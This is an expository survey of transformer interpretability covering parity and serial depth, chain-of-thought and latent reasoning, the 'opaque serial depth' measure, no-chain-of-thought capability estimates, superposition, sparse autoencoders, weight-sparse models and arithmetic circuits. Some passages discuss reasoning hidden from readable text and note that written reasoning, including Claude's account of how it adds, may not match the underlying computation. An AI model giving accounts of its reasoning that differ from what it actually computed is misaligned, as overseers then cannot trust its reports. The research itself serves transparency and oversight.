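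In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on parity and found that a single layer was enough. One layer can't carry out a three-round tree, so those models must have used another method, possibly counting. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists parity among the problems that a transformer of constant depth can't solve. Whether that is right depends on the model's numerical precision. If precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length, a constant number of layers can solve parity for strings of any length. If precision is fixed, Li and colleagues prove a stricter limit on what the model can compute, and a classic theorem shows that parity lies beyond that limit. A fixed-precision model could still solve parity on short strings.

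Models can learn the tree if training guides them towards it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, studied a harder version in which the model must also discover which *k* bits count. They first showed the model every intermediate parity, then replaced these with blanks, one level of the tree at a time. They proved that after log₂ *k* stages, the model computes one level per layer and gives the answer in a single forward pass. The proof uses a simplified transformer with a fixed function in place of a trained MLP, an attention mask matched to the tree's levels, and attention that depends only on position. It shows that gradient training can produce a tree under these favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models have one.

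*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined less constrained models on a related task, tracking the order of a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. Patching indicated that some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in a tree-like way, while others first computed whether the whole series amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, then found the remaining information by a similar tree-like method. An accurate account of one group would be wrong for the other, even though both were trained on the same problem.

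A model that must give the parity after each of eight bits needs all eight running parities, but it could compute them in parallel in three rounds by combining results over longer and longer stretches of bits. Finding a correct running parity at each position would therefore not prove that the model computed each one from the previous one.

### Written tokens as added serial steps

Generation removes the limit on serial depth, because once the model writes out a result from its last layer, the first layer of the next forward pass can use it. For parity, the model could write the running parities "1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0", so that each pass needs only the last written value and the next bit. The running parities then exist in the text, although a model's written reasoning may not be faithful to its computation.

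Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth that writes out *T* steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of *T* gates can. Each gate in a Boolean circuit combines true-or-false values, and in some circuits the gates form one long chain, each using the previous gate's output. The result holds roughly because the transformer can write out one gate's value per token. The theorem assumes fixed precision and a residual stream whose width grows with the logarithm of the input length. In their experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on three tasks that seem inherently serial, most of all in shallow models. One was iterated squaring, in which each result is the input to the next calculation.

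The number of steps matters. In Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, it grows with input length at one of three rates:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log *n* | Only slightly more than with none |
| Proportional to *n* | Simulate any finite-state automaton |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

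The abilities in the last two rows require a modified layer normalisation and an idealised form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores all others. The claim that these abilities are new also depends on standard conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. Like the theorems about shortcuts, these results show what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights.

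Adding layers can be a more efficient way to get depth than writing out steps. For the *k*-hop task, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least *k* written tokens unless it is very wide, whereas a transformer without written tokens needs only about log₂ *k* layers. Writing out the steps is slower but leaves a record of each hop.

Text also carries much less information per token than the model's internal state can. A choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens carries at most about 16 bits. The model makes that choice from a state of 768 numbers, or more than 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number, though some of that capacity may not hold useful information. Several recent designs give the model more room for intermediate results by means other than text, and in each a reader sees less of what the model computes.

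### Filler tokens and continuous vectors

The simplest addition before a model's answer is a run of meaningless tokens, such as dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to use these filler tokens to solve two algorithmic tasks that the models could not solve when they had to answer immediately. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required specially designed training examples.

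A filler token, such as a dot, gives the model another position at which to compute, with the same number of layers as every other position. Unlike written reasoning, it doesn't bring a result back to the first layer, because the dot is the same whatever the model has computed. Fillers therefore add parallel computation but hardly any serial depth. The blanks in Huang and colleagues' parity model are places to keep the intermediate parities, but a reader can't tell from the text what the model stores there.

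Continuous reasoning adds serial steps. In Coconut, the method from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024), the model uses its last internal state as the next input instead of converting it into a token, and repeats this for several steps before it writes anything. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) keeps the tokens but combines each with the previous position's final state. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also gives shallow layers access to what deeper layers computed at the previous token, which standard attention doesn't allow.

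Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something readable. In a model that writes out its reasoning, the chain ends at each token, so the opaque depth is that of one forward pass however long the reasoning runs. In a model like Coconut, which takes hidden reasoning steps without writing tokens, it is the depth of one pass times the number of hidden steps. A hundred such steps in a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B would give an opaque depth of more than a million. Sheffield and colleagues report that no openly available model with a written chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that this figure has grown slowly in recent years.

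The measure depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google, revises a whole passage over several rounds instead of adding one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the states between rounds are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues classify tokens by how they originated, which avoids having to judge each model's text. If a model learned its tokens by imitating human text, and nobody later extended them or gave them another use, they count as a readable break in the chain. This rule makes the measure easy to apply before training begins, but it still counts a chain of thought as readable after it has become gibberish.

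A looped transformer gains depth by running the same layers several times before producing each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one that can repeat a block of layers any number of times after training. Looping makes depth much easier to increase, but a looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once.

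### What models solve without writing anything down

How much serial reasoning one forward pass can do became a practical question with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Fortune (2026), following The Information, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in words. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published either architecture, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model might also need less written reasoning.

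Researchers have measured performance without written reasoning as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Think Fast* (2026) introduced a set of tasks for this. A follow-up post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used them to estimate Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, had given a median forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

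The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving too few failures to locate the halfway point. When the researchers removed the benchmarks where scores no longer varied, the estimate fell to 9.2 minutes, though they think this is probably too low.

Subramani tested serial steps more directly, with 24 short prompts that he ran at least 20 times each on Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named, and the questions differ in how they identify the city:

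| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube given as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani concludes that Astra can manage about four or five steps, and Sol two or three, when some of the steps need fairly rare facts. The decline in the table fits a limit on serial depth, but it could also occur because each extra step adds another chance to retrieve a wrong fact. The middle two rows are too close to tell apart with 50 runs each. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model took every step. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which accuracy on multi-step questions fell by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed questions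 that the model could answer by direct association.

He thinks Astra leads because looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers and lets it pass back far more than one token's worth of information. If he is right, two models of equal depth could differ greatly in how many steps they can chain. The test can't confirm his explanation, because Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways.

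Subramani also notes that the questions Astra misses would take a person who knew the facts under two minutes, although Astra's estimated horizon is many times longer. So human working time is a poor measure of serial depth. A problem may take a person half an hour because it involves many operations and people do them one at a time. If most of those operations don't depend on one another, a forward pass can do them together.

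## Concepts spread across shared components

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a parallel computation harder to describe than if each part did one job that people could name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, imagine the simpler case of an ideal image classifier in which a neuron responds only to the colour red, or only to a left-facing curve. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe the reverse mismatch, in which a model may represent what people treat as one concept in several partly overlapping ways.

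The usual explanation for why concepts are spread across shared components is superposition. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, and a model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. Each component then represents part of many features.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store three features, "Texas", "music" and "tax". It can give them directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

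**Texas = (1, 0), music = (−0.5, 0.87), tax = (−0.5, −0.87)**

The model stores the active features by adding up their directions. It reads a feature by taking the inner product of the stored state with that feature's direction, the same multiply-and-sum operation that heads use to compare a query with a key. The inner product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5, so each reading equals the feature's own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two. This unwanted contribution from other features is called interference.

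| Active features | Stored state | Readings (Texas, music, tax) | After cutting off negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Texas and music | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last column shows the readings after ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With one active feature, ReLU removes all the interference and the reading is exact. With two equally strong features, the right ones still show up, but at half their true strength. With three, the directions cancel and the state is the same as if nothing were active. When strengths are unequal, a feature can be lost even with only two active. If "Texas" has strength 1 and "music" 0.4, the readings before ReLU are 0.8 for "Texas", −0.1 for "music" and −0.7 for the third feature, so ReLU sets "music" to zero.

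The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, with each active on few inputs. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on about 0.03% of inputs. That rises to 50% if each is active on half of inputs.

The interference here is also less harmful because it is negative. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes that positive inner products cause the harm. Five features in the same plane would be 72 degrees apart, and each would add 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours. ReLU would not remove this positive interference. A neuron can subtract a fixed amount before applying ReLU, but this also weakens the true reading.

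Large models have room for many more features. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.04 in size, so thousands of features can share the space with little interference between any two. The interference still adds up when many features are active at once. With 50 others active at full strength, the typical error in reading one feature would be about 0.26.

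Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. In one experiment, small networks had to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, a ReLU network, like a purely linear one, represented only the most important features. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that as the features became sparser, the ReLU networks packed in more of them along overlapping directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that features tend to get cleaner directions if they are common, are important or need to be read accurately, while packing rare ones together does less harm.

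The plane also shows why ablating a single component can mislead, because each concept has its own direction but neither number corresponds to a single concept. Setting the first number to zero erases "Texas" completely, which suggests that this number is the "Texas" component, but it also lowers the reading for "music" from 1 to 0.75. Setting the second number to zero leaves "Texas" unaffected but makes "music" and "tax" indistinguishable, since either one then gives a reading of 0.25 for both.

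### Superposition across heads and layers

Attention heads can share jobs in a similar way. Take three phrases that begin with "keep": "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep under wraps". Suppose a model has two heads for completing them. When head A attends to "keep", it adds 2 to the score of "mind" and 1.5 to that of "wraps". When head B attends to "keep", it adds 2 to "bay" and 1.5 to "wraps". The current word determines which heads attend to "keep":

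| Current word | Heads that attend to "keep" | Score of "mind" | Score of "bay" | Score of "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | A | **2** | 0 | 1.5 |
| at | B | 0 | **2** | 1.5 |
| under | A and B | 2 | 2 | **3** |

The model completes all three phrases correctly with two heads, but the heads complete "under" correctly only in combination. Researchers call this attention superposition. Ablating head A would make the model complete "under" with "bay", which anyone who had labelled A the "mind" head would struggle to explain.

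In real models, many heads contribute to even simple completions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". More than 40 heads were needed to account for 80% of the influence that features related to "large" had on the answer. This count alone doesn't establish superposition, because the heads could carry copies of the same information. In superposition, the heads also serve other functions, and their contributions can be understood only in combination.

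A feature can also build up over several layers, since all layers add to the same stream. Layer 4 might add 0.4 in the "Texas" direction, and layers 5 and 6 might add 0.3 each, so a head in layer 7 reads the full strength of 1. Anyone who studied layer 5 alone would find a weak signal mixed with others. This also makes the order of events hard to describe step by step, because the model doesn't identify Texas at any single layer.

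### Dictionaries of features

If features are directions and not components, researchers have to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate small network that they train on a model's activations. It converts a state *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which most entries are zero:

***f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)**

Here *W* is a matrix, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are fixed lists, and *g* is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The entries of *f* are called latents. Each latent has its own direction, and the SAE reconstructs the state by adding these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents. Researchers then name each latent by looking at the texts that activate it. In the plane example, most states lie along three lines, so an SAE with three latents could recover "Texas", "music"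 and "tax" from the two numbers.

An SAE describes a state but not how the model computed it. Several related tools cover more of the computation:

| Tool | What it reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place in the model | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP | That MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The input to one layer's MLP | Part of the output of that MLP and of those in later layers |
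| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers | All of those activations, from one shared list of latents |

A transcoder's latents replace the MLP's neurons, so each latent links something the MLP responds to with something it writes. Researchers use these links to build attribution graphs. Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders handle features that span several layers. For example, separate SAEs for layers 4, 5 and 6 might find three partial versions of a "Texas" feature, while a crosscoder could find a single feature.

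### What the dictionaries miss

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the difference between the original state and the reconstructed one is an unlabeled error term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one SAE after each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Together the SAEs had 425,984 latents, compared with 239,616 MLP neurons in the model itself. The model with the SAEs inserted still gave the same outputs as the original only when the error terms were added back, fixed at their values for the original input. A description that lists only the latents therefore leaves out whatever the error terms contribute.

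Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. Draye and colleagues trained some on GPT-2 that had a replacement score above 80%. This score is the share of traced influence from input to output that passes through latents rather than error terms, so up to a fifth of that influence could lack a readable explanation.

The latents an SAE finds may not match the model's own features. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. For example, a latent for capital cities might split into separate latents for European and Asian capitals. In feature absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. A "capital city" latent might not activate on "Paris" because a "Paris" latent already encodes that Paris is a capital.

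The penalty on active latents encourages absorption. Suppose "Paris" activates two features, "capital city" and "French", each at strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. If the penalty is the sum of the latents' values, using one latent for each feature gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing midway between the two directions reconstructs the same state with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The combined latent therefore has a lower penalty, even if the model uses the two features separately.

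Both problems make the description depend on the size of the dictionary. An account of one forward pass might contain the step "capital city" with a small SAE and "European capital" with a larger one, even though the model is the same. Barez and colleagues list other failure modes of SAEs, including features that differ between training runs, duplicates, and latents that never activate.

A dictionary can even change the apparent order of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a toy model of true-or-false logic whose real circuit was known. They could rewrite a circuit with several consecutive steps as a sum of single-step circuits. The resulting explanation matched the model's behaviour but not how it reached its answers. The toy model doesn't establish how often the same thing happens in language models.

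Some researchers question whether learned dictionaries are needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb form, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct form, and replacing only those neurons with their averages removed almost all of it. Circuits made of SAE latents needed at least as many components to reach the same accuracy.

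Earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders (SAEs) over neurons partly because they used the MLP's final output. Arora and colleagues instead measured the neurons inside the MLP, before it mixes their values, which reduced circuit size by a factor of about 100. A better method for ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs. They also found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering these neurons.

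These results weaken the case for SAE features as the default unit of analysis, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that matters for verb agreement may do something else in other texts, and the agreement test used sentences built from four simple templates.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that a circuit built from a learned dictionary may reflect the dictionary as well as the model. At OpenAI, they instead trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

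After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited how many activations could be nonzero at once, to about one in four.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task was to close a string with either a single or double quotation mark, and another depended on whether a variable held a string or a set. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15 when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the correct continuation a typical probability of about 86%.

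Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only a task's circuit from a sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single neuron or a single number that a component reads or writes. It works in two steps:

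1. The first MLP computes two values at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either type of mark and so detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value as its key and the second as its value. From the end of the string, it attends to the opening mark and copies the type, which determines the closing mark.

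Like the induction circuit, this circuit can almost be described in ordered steps. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, which leaves little room for other functions. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head detects a nested list when the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close only one level. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is better evidence for the description than fitting the examples used to find it.

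Gao and colleagues used the same circuit to test for superposition across layers. Two neighbouring attention layers wrote to the same number in the residual stream, so the nesting depth might have existed only in their combination. Deleting the second layer's contribution raised the model's loss by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a linear function of the first layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. They concluded that the second layer mostly amplified the first, and treated the second layer as redundant.

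### Limits of weight-sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion for other work, and scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a comment by one of the paper's authors, calls the extra computation "a terrible cost", but says that in return the approach makes it certain that features interact through few connections, none of which exist only because of interference.

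At a fixed size, making a model sparser also gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights improve on both measures, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. Sparsity did not remove superposition completely, and in harder tasks some concepts were still spread across several nodes that also did other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider models might fix this, since theirs were thousands of numbers wide and typical SAEs have millions of latents. They also suggest an alternative, that a small amount of superposition may always be an advantage.

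Later work supports the claim about sparse training more than the claim about individual circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks in ordinary English. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, and the difference on the third was weaker and less consistent.

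Drori then tested the search method by asking for a circuit that did something the model had never learned, completing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10. In circuits for real tasks, some nodes played a different role than in the full model. These failures concern the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori also replaced removed values with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

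Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well, and they describe these results as preliminary.

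### Making attention sparse after training

Draye and colleagues started from existing models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B. They added a gate to every possible attention link between two token positions, so that a closed gate blocks all information through that link. Further training then minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target:

**minimise the number of open links, subject to loss ≤ *τ***

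*τ* was slightly above each model's original loss, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo used 0.44%. For GPT-2, that is well under one link per token position in each head.

The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter when continuing a sequence of letters by copying an earlier occurrence. The sparse version needed 9, most of which showed the regular pattern of induction heads. Across several tasks in both models, the number of heads fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and the number of links between components by a factor of 5.4 to 97. The method makes attention sparse but leaves the MLPs and the heads' weights dense, so a head that takes part in fewer computations may still have more than one function.

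### Architecture or training

The two experiments suggest that the transformer architecture doesn't by itself require as much entanglement as dense models have. Gao and colleagues used nearly the same design as GPT-2, and Draye and colleagues began with GPT-2's own weights. In both cases, a training objective that favoured few connections produced much simpler circuits. Ordinary training rewards accurate prediction whether or not the computation behind it is simple.

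But superposition may still be necessary in practice because it lets a model store more features in the same space. The extra compute that weight-sparse models need indicates how much ability a developer would give up by avoiding superposition at a fixed budget. Sparse attention needed far less compute and increased loss only slightly, but it addresses only part of the problem.

Nobody has shown that either method works at the scale of the most capable models. The weight-sparse models solved simple tasks in Python, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way or to interpret existing ones fully. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. OLMo-7B is larger but still far from the frontier, and Draye and colleagues did not have the resources to train cross-layer transcoders for it, so their analysis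 of features covers only GPT-2.

Components can still work in parallel after sparse training separates them. In the sparse GPT-2, five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 before. All five read from the same word and wrote directly to the final position, and none depended on another's output.

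## Several partial computations behind one answer

In arithmetic, parallel components can divide the work more sharply than the five heads in the sparse GPT-2 do. Each component computes a different property of the answer, and the answer is the number that has all of those properties.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in a single forward pass. They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features and computed an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To label the features, they plotted each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

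The graph contains two main pathways:

- In the rough pathway, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- In the last-digit pathway, features for the final 6 and the final 9 activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

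The numbers 85, 95 and 105 all end in 5, and 95 is the closest to 92. Neither the last digit nor the rough estimate is enough to determine the answer, but together they are. On paper, a person would add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1. Claude describes the same method when asked how it adds, but neither pathway carries a 1. The rough pathway doesn't need to, because it estimates the sum of the whole numbers, including their last digits.

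Lindsey and colleagues call the middle feature in each pathway a lookup-table feature, since it matches a pair of inputs to a property of their sum. There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. Suppose a unit receives a contribution *u* from the first number and *v* from the second, and is active when their total is above zero. We want it to respond to every sum equal to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

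**[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)]**

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the unit also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore has to build on features for narrower combinations. Each pathway is a sequence of steps, although the two run in parallel.

Anthropic's researchers tested the graph on Claude itself by suppressing groups of features, setting them to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway but left the rough pathway mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the pathways don't predict every wrong answer exactly. Suppressing the rough-size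 features weakened the rough pathway and left the last-digit pathway alone. The researchers held the attention weights fixed, so the results leave out any effect of changing where heads attend.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication comes next. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result supports the feature's label better than another addition prompt would, because the researchers had chosen the label by looking at simple sums.

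Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes.

### Numbers as angles on circles

The last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10. Models can also compute other remainders, for example by representing numbers as positions on circles. On a circle of period *T*, the number *a* has the angle 360° × *a*/*T*, so numbers that differ by *T* share a position. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 450°, which is the same position as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

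Researchers first found this method in small networks that they had trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, trace it to Nanda and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 for transformers with a single layer. A later paper named it the Clock algorithm. A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine, and combine two angles with identities such as

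**cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β**

The same later paper found that some one-layer transformers use a different method, which it named Pizza. These networks first compute waves based on half the angle of the sum, then convert them to the full angle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three general-purpose language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They described each number from 0 to 99 with nine values, namely the number itself and its cosine and sine on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

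To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers fitted the helix to the models' internal states and patched in the fitted state instead of the real one. At the best layer in GPT-J, patching in the real state raised the score of the correct sum by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. The helix did less well on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where a general-purpose compression of the state with no assumed shape preserved more of the effect. The models probably encode other information about numbers too.

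GPT-J adds two numbers in a clear order across its layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the final position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into token scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the middle MLPs combine the two helices, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses the cosine identity. Within that middle stage, the model need not finish computing one circle before it starts another.

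### Working 6 + 8 on four circles

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers in this way. Several of them work at Goodfire, whose blog post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as its example. The next table extends that example to the circle of period 20 and adds the angles.

| Period | Position and angle of 6 | Position and angle of 8 | Position and angle of the sum |
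|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) |
| 5 | 1 (72°) | 3 (216°) | 4 (288°) |
| 10 | 6 (216°) | 8 (288°) | 4 (144°) |
| 20 | 6 (108°) | 8 (144°) | 14 (252°) |

No row uses the result of another. To see how the rows combine, suppose that each circle adds to the score of every candidate answer *n* the cosine of the angle between *n* and the sum. This is a simplification, but it shows what each circle contributes:

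| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Circles with short periods separate 14 from its neighbours, and those with longer periods separate it from more distant numbers with the same last digit. Four of the circles put 14 and 34 at the same point because their periods all divide 20, but Llama also has circles of period 50 and 100, which separate the two numbers. The circle of period 100 could in principle identify every number below 100 by itself. However, 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would be enough to confuse them.

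In Llama, 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, account for most of that MLP's contribution to addition. When Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%, whereas zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Even within a group, no single neuron has to encode the sum's position on the circle. Each neuron adds a vector in the circle's plane, and together the vectors point to the answer.

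Zeroing just the two neurons of period 2 moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. This is consistent with the simplified scores, where removing the circle of period 2 shrinks the lead of 14 over 15 from 2.93 to 0.93.

### Eight months after June

The same neurons help Llama answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out "eight months after June" by treating June as 6, adding 8 to get 14, and later converting 14 to February. It uses this addition even though language models are known to represent the months on their own circle, with a period of 12, where a rotation could take June to February. The sum appears at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer month at the final position until layers 22 to 25.

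Patching experiments support the idea that Llama computes 14 as an intermediate step. Copying the part of the state that encodes the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make Llama answer "February". With the same part copied from a months question into an addition prompt, Llama gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 also gave different numbers, although both correspond to September.

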